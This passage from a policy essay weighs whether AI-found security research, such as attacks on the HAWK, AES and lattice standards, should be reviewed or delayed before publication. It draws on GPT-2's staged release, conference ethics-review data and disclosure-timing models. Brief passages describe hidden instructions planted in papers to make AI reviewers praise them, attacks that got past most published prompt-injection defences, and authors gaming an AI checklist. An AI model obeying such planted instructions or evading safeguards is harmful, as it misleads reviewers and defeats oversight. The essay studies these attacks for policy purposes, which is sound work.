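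The disguise hides this symmetry too, so an attacker has to recover it separately for each key. This step takes most of the computation because it requires repeatedly finding the shortest step between points in a smaller grid. For a scheme of size n, this grid has n/2 + 1 dimensions, or 257 for the version called HAWK-512. Once the attacker has the symmetry, the method of van Gent and Pulles recovers the key from it. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that key recovery fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. (Aumasson's starting figure of 128 bits for one version was lower because such estimates depend on what the analyst counts.) Neither attack is practical, but Straznickas and Weis did recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, in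 a few hours on a single server.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published the attack method with demonstration code on July 28. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, explained in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people could still use HAWK securely, but only in a form too inefficient to compete with other schemes. No company had to change any software. If the paper had appeared after phones and payment terminals had used HAWK for ten years, every one of those devices might have needed larger keys or a new scheme.

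Anthropic's other July result, the attack on seven-round AES, concerned one of the most widely deployed ciphers. Earlier attacks on the seven-round version had to try 256 values at one stage. Claude Mythos found a way to avoid this, which made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of chosen data under one key, which is more than a billion times as much data as people now produce in a year.

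The paper therefore put no AES user at risk, and Anthropic published it as openly as the attack on HAWK. A reviewer who asked only whether AES was widely used would have held the paper back for no benefit. The deployment condition has to apply to the exact version that the attack works on, because the same name can cover both a widely used system and a variant used only in research.

### The lattice results

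Anthropic's November results came closer to systems that people rely on. They concern the mathematics behind ML-KEM, a NIST standard for two computers to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) notes that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM. Messaging systems such as Signal and iMessage also use it. ML-DSA has spread more slowly, though some organisations have begun to sign software with it.

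These standards use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which makes them efficient. The best practical attacks did not use that structure, and cryptographers generally treated such lattices as about as hard to break as irregular ones. Anthropic's model found an algorithm for quantum computers that exploits the structure.

The computation needed for earlier attacks grows exponentially with n, the size of each structured block. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the computation needed for the new attack grows quasi-polynomially, roughly like n raised to the power of log n. When n doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ grows from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while n^(log₂ n) grows only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The new attack therefore needs far less computation for very large blocks.

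Those numbers show only how the required work grows. The full formula has another multiplier in the exponent, which grows with the number of blocks. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add blocks for more security, so the new method performs badly against them. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. Anthropic found no improved attack that runs on ordinary computers, and none on mainstream lattice schemes without the special structure. Some of its results strengthened the theory behind those schemes.

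Experts described the finding very differently. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". Ryan advised people who already used the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change was more likely to expose their data. Both can be right, since Aaronson was describing how the difficulty grows as lattices get ever larger, and Ryan was describing the lattice sizes used in actual products. Users today need to know about the sizes in use, but a reviewer also has to consider whether the theory will soon lead someone to an attack that needs less computation.

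Even the paper's title leaked before publication. According to Aaronson, Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers who had advance notice of the work, posted a cryptographic hash of the title, a short fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known it, without revealing it at the time. Michael DeBono then recovered the title by using AI models to guess plausible wordings until one matched the hash. The title named the kind of lattice under attack, so specialists could tell from it which systems to worry about.

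### Three findings and three decisions

In July, Anthropic wrote that it would be prudent to consider what researchers should do if a model found an attack with immediate effects on real systems. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI faced that question in practice because of the weaknesses in deployed encryption.

| | HAWK | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployment** | None; a candidate standard | Wide; the results concern the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Wide; some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
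| **Practicality of the attack** | Practical only against a small test version | Far from practical, even with a large quantum computer | Not public; US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat |
| **Ease of replacement** | Easy; the designers withdrew it in a day | Hard; browsers and messaging systems already use ML-KEM | Hard; the two companies expect their own migration to run into 2027 |
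| **Disclosure** | Designers told in June; method and code public on July 28 | Experts told by November 16; papers public on November 30 | Government told; existence confirmed in December; methods withheld |

The companies disclosed least where people depended on the target and would struggle to replace it, which fits the deployment condition. But deployment alone did not lead Anthropic to withhold its methods. It published the lattice results in full, although they also concerned deployed systems that would be hard to replace. The most obvious difference between the lattice results and the undisclosed weaknesses is how close each attack may be to working.

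The length of the delay doesn't depend on how widely a scheme is used either. HAWK's designers had at least four weeks' private notice about a scheme that nobody used, while CIRG's members had two weeks with results about standards in most browsers. Anthropic may have wanted more time to check the HAWK attack, or the rumours in November may have hurried publication. In any case, a rule that set longer delays for more widely used schemes would have delayed the results about the browser standards longer than the HAWK attack.

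The 2022 attack on SIKE was practical against a version proposed for real use, unlike the attacks on HAWK-512 and the lattice standards. Castryck and Decru published it openly, and almost nobody relied on SIKE. Together with the lattice results, this suggests that researchers can publish an attack if it is impractical or the scheme is little used, and that secrecy becomes attractive only when an attack on a widely used system may soon work.

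That is a sensible rule, but these cases don't prove it. Anthropic took part in all three decisions of 2026, so they may reflect one company's habits more than any general principle. The political situation also changed. By December the Trump administration had reportedly asked the companies to pause their cryptography research, and it was consulting closely with them on what to disclose. The table is equally consistent with a rule that companies withhold whatever the government asks them to.

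Outsiders also can't check how practical the undisclosed attacks are, and much of the comparison depends on that. If the attacks prove nearly as impractical as the lattice attack, the companies were more cautious in December than in November for some other reason. A finding that a company and a government had kept completely secret would not appear in the table. A better test would need many findings from different laboratories, including some that researchers released without review, along with a record of what attackers and defenders did afterwards.

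### What a usable threshold would measure

The phrase "widely used in critical systems" is too vague for a researcher to judge whether a result needs review. A better threshold would be based on estimates of how many people or machines depend on the exact thing under attack, how much harm its failure would cause, and how long it would take to repair or replace.

The number of users can be hard to find. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026) reports that the NSA's December advice included making an inventory of every place where a system depends on cryptography. Operators would not need that advice if they already had complete lists. A reviewer can still make a useful estimate, because even a rough one would distinguish HAWK, which almost nobody uses, from the encryption in web browsers, which billions of people use. The estimate should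 also include people who will become users soon. If a manufacturer is about to put a component into millions of cars, the researchers should warn it before production begins, even though nobody uses the component yet.

Severity depends on what an attacker can do and whether many systems would fail together. A fooled sign detector might cause one crash, but if thousands of cars run the same software, the trick may work on all of them. In cryptography, once computers stop accepting an old signature scheme, new forgeries made with it are useless. But upgrading broken encryption doesn't protect messages that spies have already collected, so the reviewer also has to ask how long those messages will stay sensitive.

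The choice between publishing and waiting depends most on how long a repair takes, which varies widely. Microsoft needed about five months to fix the EchoLeak vulnerability, while Waymo had already updated its cars when it filed a recall in December 2025 over their behavior around stopped school buses. Officials in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after Waymo's update, so a fast repair may still be incomplete.

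Replacing encryption takes much longer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets December 31, 2027, as the end date for a pilot migration alone. According to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, while existing systems have until 2035. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA had warned that some devices bought today may be impossible to secure later.

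Owners can shorten these times. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their migrations several years from now, but moved the date to the first half of 2027 after learning about the weaknesses. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to switch algorithms as the real measure of readiness. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also wants systems that can change algorithms without a complete rebuild. Ben-Sasson heads StarkWare, a company built on an alternative to lattices, and so has a stake in persuading people to diversify. When a system is easier to change, its users need a shorter delay before publication, so other researchers can see the work sooner.

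A review makes most sense when all three estimates are high, and a very low value for any of them is usually a reason to skip it. Billions of people might use a flawed film-recommendation model, but little would happen if someone fooled it. If a service has a dangerous flaw that one company can repair overnight, researchers can call the company and wait a day before publishing. Research on breaking encryption that protects banks and will take years to replace clearly deserves a review. So do attacks on ML-KEM, but the November results show that such a review can reasonably end in full publication. Researchers can use the threshold to identify which targets call for care, but somebody still has to judge whether the attack could work.

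## Can experts tell which research is security-relevant before publication?

To judge whether a paper is security-relevant before publication, a reviewer has to estimate how much it would help an attacker beyond what is already available. Appearances can mislead, because an alarming paper may describe something criminals can already find in a manual, and a dull-looking theorem may supply the one step they lacked. Reviewers can pass a dangerous paper or hold up a harmless one. Brundage and colleagues doubted in 2018 that anyone could sort research this way with confidence, and there is now some evidence on how well people do it.

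### What a reviewer can know in advance

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) splits the likelihood of misuse into three questions: whether an AI system can do a particular harmful thing at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether people use it that way (observed use). The framework is about AI systems, but a reviewer can ask similar questions about a paper that describes an attack, such as whether the attack would work, whether it beats the methods attackers already have, and whether anyone is using it.

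The plausibility of a misuse is the easiest thing to check before release. In red-teaming, developers ask experts to try to produce the harmful result as an attacker would. One success shows that the misuse is possible, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which a model did better when researchers put "Take a deep breath" before the task. They suggest a safety margin, so that testers count a misuse as plausible if the system comes close enough that later improvements could make it succeed.

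Performance takes longer to measure and requires a comparison. In 2023, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. Kreps and Kriner ran a better test of a different risk. They sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI, and the legislators answered the AI letters only slightly less often. Researchers can't test every misuse this way. For example, it would be unethical to give a real propaganda agency a new tool to see how the agency used it.

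Reviewers can't observe how a paper will be misused before it is published. They can look at what attackers do with similar tools, but that can mislead. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. The analysts correctly saw that encryption mattered to security, but they failed to predict who would misuse it and how.

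Before publication, a reviewer can usually tell whether a harmful use is plausible, can sometimes estimate how well it would work, and has to guess whether anyone will attempt it. Some of the criteria that Hagendorff proposed in 2019 are likewise easier to judge than others. They cover how much harm the knowledge could do, how soon, how easily people could get it, how much skill they would need, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. A reviewer can learn a good deal about the necessary skill and equipment from the paper itself, but how soon somebody will misuse it depends on people the reviewer doesn't know. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that attackers have to notice a capability before they can use it, and will keep using it only if it is worth the effort.

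### GPT-2 and the misuse that didn't come

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. It instead released a smaller model with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 1.5 billion in the full model.

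Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making its work harder to check, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, even if they didn't think this model was especially risky.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between stages it looked for misuse and shared the models with outside researchers. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism researchers showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

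By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his own version in defiance of OpenAI's plan, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. Later in August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size replica.

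When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. People surveyed by Cornell researchers had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so OpenAI expected releasing the full model to add little danger.

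*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-2 (2019), relied partly on monitoring public forums. This could miss serious threats, because unskilled troublemakers may discuss their plans there but a government's propaganda unit will not. The best demonstration of harm on a real website came from Max Weiss, a Harvard student. In October 2019 he used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho Medicaid proposal and submitted them to the federal comment site, where they made up more than half the total. Weiss then told the government, which removed them.

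The kind of misuse OpenAI feared did appear once models improved. In May 2024 the company reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its products, none of which had gained much of an audience. OpenAI had therefore identified a real kind of misuse about five years early, but in a model too weak to be of much use to the people it was worried about.

The concern about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm. OpenAI's decision to hold the model back might explain the lack of misuse that spring and summer, but no wave of misuse followed after November, when anyone could download the full version. The false alarm did little harm, since the delay lasted less than nine months. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni,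 who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Staged release also let OpenAI see how people used a small model before deciding whether to release a larger one, which is evidence a reviewer normally lacks. A mathematical attack can seldom be released in stages, because readers who have the central idea have most of what they need to carry it out.

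### How much AI helped beginners in a laboratory

The Cornell surveys measured what readers thought of GPT-2's text. A controlled trial comes closer to measuring what an attacker would gain, because it compares people who are given the AI with people who have only the tools they already had.

Fears about AI and biology rest partly on written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems. This might suggest that a beginner with such a model could do a virologist's work.

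Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models while attempting tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In a further analysis, they also estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

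That range runs from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could not detect a small effect. Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI is safe in a beginner's hands today. It is better evidence about prediction, since anyone relying on the written test would have expected AI to help the novices much more than it did. The novices still had to handle the equipment and notice when something had gone wrong.

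Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory, a summer and 153 participants to study one kind of misuse. Reviewers could not commission a trial like this for every worrying paper, so most decisions will rest on weaker evidence, such as test scores.

### Ethics review at AI conferences

AI conferences have the largest public record of experts sorting AI papers by possible harm, though security is only a small part of what the experts look for. In 2020 NeurIPS introduced its ethics review and began asking authors to state their work's broader impact.

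Authors differ widely over what counts as a risk, even though they know their work best. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) found that some impact statements from 2020 warned about malicious actors, while others denied any negative impact. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) surveyed papers on the security of language-processing systems and found that most did not mention misuse and none discussed dual use.

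*CyberEvolver* (2026), which is about AI hacking agents that improve themselves as they work, acknowledges that such agents could make unauthorized attacks cheaper. *KaliBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models use the hacking tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, states in its ethics checklist that the work raises no ethical issues. A conference that relied on these declarations would scrutinize *CyberEvolver* more closely because it was more candid.

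Outside reviewers disagree too. In 2021 NeurIPS had two separate committees review each of 882 papers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 23 papers in one set of reviews and 22 in the other, with only three papers in both. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.11 on these figures. Reviewers also disagree about scientific merit. An earlier NeurIPS experiment suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

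The ethics specialists who read the flagged papers did only slightly better. When two of them read the same paper, both found an issue about 39% of the time, neither did about 35% of the time, and they disagreed the remaining 26% of the time. Reviewers had flagged some papers merely because they disliked them. Through a later keyword search, the organisers also found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that the reviewers had missed.

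False flags continued in 2022, when 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical issue, according to Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained that reviewers for language-processing conferences flagged a "huge majority" of papers without giving a reason, or wrote something like "no ethical concerns" as the reason.

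The table below shows how few papers conferences flag or reject on ethical grounds. The 2020 NeurIPS figures are the organisers' own, published on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), and later totals come from NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2024). The other two rows cover the North American and the main international conferences on computational linguistics, with figures from NAACL (2021) and ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

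| Conference | Submissions | Ethics flags or reviews | Rejections on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NeurIPS 2020** | 9,467 | 13 reviewed | 4 |
| **NeurIPS 2021, main track** | 9,122 | 265 flagged (2.9%) | 1 |
| **NAACL 2021, main track** | 1,797 | 143 referred (8%) | 1 after conditional acceptance |
| **NeurIPS 2023** | 13,321 | 502 flagged (3.8%) | Not reported |
| **ACL 2024** | Not reported | 391 flagged | 4 recommended |
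| **NeurIPS 2024** | 17,491 | 958 flagged (5.5%) | Not reported |

The rejection rate is low partly because the organisers wanted to educate authors rather than police them, so we can't infer from it how many papers were dangerous. The rise in flags at NeurIPS could likewise be due to riskier research or just more anxious reviewers.

The ACL figures are more encouraging about specialists. The ethics chairs selected 75 of the 391 flagged papers for a full review. Of the 56 decisions they listed, only one was that the paper had no issue. The chairs' quick first pass had removed nearly all the false flags, although nobody checked how many real problems it also removed.

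Ethics review is an imperfect guide to security review, because even the "privacy and security" category at NeurIPS includes matters such as consent. Reviewers asked one narrow question about attackers might agree more often. But experts can still disagree, as the US government's biosecurity advisers did in 2012 over research on H5N1 bird flu.

NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) called ethics review highly valuable but "very difficult to execute well". The chairs thought a conference committee was the wrong group to do it, and that as much of it as possible should happen before authors submit. Early review also matters for security because many authors post their papers online before a conference has reviewed them.

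### Why rare dangers produce false alarms

If dangerous papers are rare enough, most of the papers that even good reviewers flag will not be dangerous. The following figures are invented. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of dangerous papers and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, which is far better than anything in the conference record. The table compares a review of all AI papers with a review of one narrow field.

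| Invented figures | All AI papers | One narrow field |
|---|---|---|
| **Papers reviewed** | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| **Dangerous papers** | 100 | 50 |
| **Dangerous papers flagged (80%)** | 80 | 40 |
| **Harmless papers flagged (2%)** | 1,998 | 19 |
| **Flags that are right** | 80 of 2,078 (about 4%) | 40 of 59 (about 68%) |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, but one paper in a thousand is dangerous across AI, compared with one in twenty in the narrow field. If d is the number of dangerous papers and h the number of harmless ones, the share of flags that are right is 0.8d / (0.8d + 0.02h). When h is a thousand times d, most flags fall on harmless papers.

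The reviewers would have to cut their false-alarm rate in the broad review from 2% to 0.08%, or one harmless paper in 1,250, for about half their flags to be right. OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-2. Its software detected about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, because most text online did not come from GPT-2.

If only 4% of flags were correct, authors would soon see them as a nuisance, and reviewers might start approving flagged papers with little scrutiny. Review would also delay nearly 2,000 harmless papers. This is a strong argument for the narrow scope that supporters of limited review favour.

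A narrower review misses more dangerous papers. If the 1,000 papers are part of the 100,000, reviewers never see the other 50 dangerous papers, and they catch 40 instead of the 80 that a broad review would catch. Reviewers may also wrongly flag a larger share of harmless papers in a narrow field, because harmless papers on breaking encryption look much like dangerous ones. If they flagged 10% of the harmless papers there, only 40 of 135 flags would be right, or about 30%, though that is still several times the broad review's rate.

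A second reading can help too, as the ACL chairs found. Suppose a new panel with the same error rates rereads the 2,078 papers from the broad review. If its mistakes are independent of the first panel's, it flags 64 of the dangerous papers and about 40 of the harmless ones, so about 62% of the papers it flags are dangerous. But 36 of the 100 dangerous papers now get through. In practice, two panels would often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

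The calculation shows why a reviewer's skill matters less than which papers reach the reviewer. A laboratory can't use it to decide how many papers to hold back, because nobody knows the real proportion of dangerous papers and danger is a matter of degree.

### What makes a paper easier or harder to judge

Experts can most easily recognize security relevance in papers with a named target and a working attack. A reviewer can identify who uses the target, run the attack and measure the resources it needs, as cryptographers could with the attack on HAWK. Bengio and colleagues wrote that a common problem at NeurIPS in 2021 was publishing an attack on a live system without first warning the people responsible for it. An ordinary reviewer can spot that without predicting anything, by asking whether the system is in use and whether the authors have told its owner.

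The security relevance of general methods is much harder to judge before publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that much AI research develops capabilities with many uses, which makes its risks difficult to assess early. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues presented generative adversarial networks, a way of training two models against each other so that one learns to produce realistic images. Their pictures of faces were small and blurry. Within five years the method could generate convincing portraits of people who did not exist, and propagandists were using them as profile photographs for fake accounts. A security reviewer in 2014 might have imagined this, but would have had no good reason to single out that paper from hundreds of others.

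In 1994 Daniel Simon published a quantum algorithm for an artificial problem with no obvious use. It helped inspire Peter Shor's algorithm of the same year, which would let a large quantum computer break most public-key encryption then in use. A reviewer could have recognised the danger in Shor's paper at once, but could hardly have foreseen it from Simon's.

Some results matter for security only in combination. Hagendorff distinguished single inventions from a series of small ones that gradually add up to something dangerous, and gave fake video as an example of such a series. Each paper in the series may add so little that publishing it looks harmless, and by the time the danger is clear, most of the papers are public. A reviewer would need to consider what a paper adds to everything already published, including work in other fields. Attackers can now use capable AI models to search that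 literature too.

Growing numbers of submissions make these problems worse. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the organisers had to recruit more inexperienced reviewers, and even experienced reviewers struggled with new topics. AI systems that write papers could increase the number of submissions much faster. In the invented example of a broad review, ten times as many papers with the same 100 dangerous ones would produce about 20,000 false alarms, and only 0.4% of the flags would be right. AI-generated research may also include more dangerous results, in which case a larger share of the flags would be right, but reviewers would also miss more dangerous papers.

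### Whether AI could do the screening

AI can read 100,000 papers, which is too many for any panel to read. There is little direct evidence on whether it can identify the dangerous ones, but related work gives some idea.

AI models can screen for a narrow kind of danger with few false alarms. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that Anthropic had trained to stop its Claude model from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. The filters blocked more than 95% of a large set of artificial attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and made it refuse an additional 0.38% or so of its ordinary traffic. If a filter did as well on the invented 100,000 papers, about 20% of its flags would be right, compared with 4% for the human reviewers. That would make it a useful first pass before expert review. But the filters looked for known topics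 in conversations, and a new result in mathematics may contain none of the words or ideas they had learned to recognise.

AI may also be better than people at predicting how research will turn out. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether their system and human experts could predict which of two research ideas would work better in practice. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%, which is about chance. Predicting a benchmark score is easier than predicting what a criminal will do with a paper, so the experts' result is as much a reason to doubt human reviewers as a reason to use AI.

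Conferences have mostly tested whether AI helps with ordinary reviewing. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) designed an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with a language model, or with a language model and structured guidance. The experiment can show whether AI improves reviews in general, but NeurIPS did not design it to measure whether reviewers notice security risks.

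Authors can also try to fool the screener. At NeurIPS in 2024, a language model checked authors' answers to the conference's ethics and reproducibility checklist. Most survey respondents found it useful, but *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) found that authors could get better marks by inventing justifications. In July 2025, Nikkei reported that 17 papers online contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. An author could hide similar instructions to get a dangerous method past a security filter, or describe the method in harmless terms.

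As well as reading a paper, a stronger AI reviewer could try out the attack, work out what resources it needs and compare it with existing methods. That would give human experts performance evidence they seldom have time to collect. But a model that can do this for encryption can also find new attacks, which is why Anthropic now limits such work on Claude. An independent panel checking a cryptanalysis paper with the best available models might therefore need permission from the laboratory that wrote the paper.

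## Would delay protect defenders for long enough?

Delaying publication of an attack protects people only if defenders learn about the weakness, find a fix and get it to everyone who needs it before an attacker makes the same discovery. If they don't, the researchers have given up the benefits of publishing and someone may carry out the attack anyway.

### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the general benefits of open science and asked only whether publishing a result would increase or reduce misuse. They first considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by making the discovery themselves or by learning it from other criminals. Researchers often argue that another group would soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe rejected that as a reason to publish because every group could make the same argument. They wanted researchers to ask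 which decision they would like the whole field to make.

Attackers also have to notice a paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A leading intelligence service may be above the zone and a petty thief below it. Researchers can partly choose whom they help by choosing what to release. Working code helps people with little skill, a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one, and the bare idea mostly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves.

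A paper helps defenders if it tells them something new, they can act on it, and it brings more people to the problem. A fix also has to exist and spread. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners would have had to change the locks building by building. By contrast, a company that finds a flaw in its own website can fix it for every visitor at once.

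Shevlane and Dafoe thought software flaws were an unusually good case for openness. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and updates spread over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws without help. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown graduates who copied GPT-2, contrasted OpenAI's wait of several months with the month or so that is common for software flaws.

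Misuse of AI exploits people's habits more often than flaws in software. In 2019 criminals used a synthetic copy of a chief executive's voice to commit fraud by phone. The fraud relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor phone calls to use it. Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. When the developers of Grover, a program that writes fake news, filtered its articles through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to catch afterwards.

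Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that a paper on such threats adds less to the defences of a big technology company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and would probably have made the discovery itself. They tentatively concluded that publication would help attackers more than defenders in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

### How patching has changed

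Later evidence supports their point about habits. In July 2025, six years after the telephone fraud, Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity.

Shevlane and Dafoe said less about attacks on AI models, which are a different problem. A company that runs a model on its own servers can easily distribute a fix, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak for all its customers. Finding a fix that lasts is much harder. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against attempts to trick language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of those defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. A company can therefore block a particular trick within days and still be vulnerable to a variation of it.

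Software has become a weaker example of easy repair. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025, because AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help with patching. In November, outages at several organisations, including JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems.

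Confirming a security flaw often takes longer than patching it. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes maintaining curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Deciding whether a report describes a real flaw takes hours or days, and the fix is usually quick after that. So far, AI can help less with fixing flaws than with finding them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without also changing how the program behaved, though newer models may do better.

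Even a good patch may not remove the risk. In *X.js* (2026), which covers packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, almost half of the 2026 security advisories concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. The share was at most 10% in any year through 2024. The later advisories may concern different code, so they don't prove that the patches failed, but an attacker who reads about one flaw has good reason to look for another nearby. Operators can't patch some systems without interrupting an essential service, and OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* recommends protecting those systems in other ways.

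Software flaws remain easier to repair than social habits, so the comparison Shevlane and Dafoe drew still holds. The gap has narrowed since 2020, mostly because software has become harder to repair.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose researchers find a flaw today. Let P be the number of months defenders need to fix it if the researchers publish, and S the number they need if the researchers tell only the defenders. S is usually larger, because a public warning brings in more help and pressures people who are slow to act. Let R be the number of months until an attacker rediscovers the flaw.

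If the researchers publish, attackers can use the flaw for P months. If the researchers delay, attackers can use it for S − R months, from month R to month S, or not at all if R is greater than S. Delay is therefore better when S − R is less than P, which is the same as when R is greater than S − P.

With P = 6 and S = 9, secrecy slows the repair by three months, so secrecy is worthwhile only if rediscovery takes longer than three months.

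| Months until rediscovery (R) | Months of exposure if published | Months of exposure if delayed |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6 | 7 |
| **3** | 6 | 6 |
| **8** | 6 | 1 |
| **12** | 6 | 0 |

If one company runs the product and needs no outside help, S and P are about the same and almost any delay helps. If nobody can ever fix the flaw, delay only postpones the exposure by R months. That may still help if people use the time to stop relying on the target.

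The model's most important omission is that publication gives the method to many more attackers than a single rediscovery does. Suppose that a month of exposure after publication does k times as much harm as a month after one rediscovery. Delay is then better when S − R is less than k × P. With P = 6 and S = 9, delay is at least as good as publication once k reaches 1.5, however soon the rediscovery comes. k may often be far higher, since publication reaches everyone in the Goldilocks zone. But it can also be low, because a single intelligence service might do more damage than a hundred thieves, or the rediscoverer might sell the method to all of them. Victims of a secret attack also don't know to protect themselves, which makes a rediscovery more harmful.

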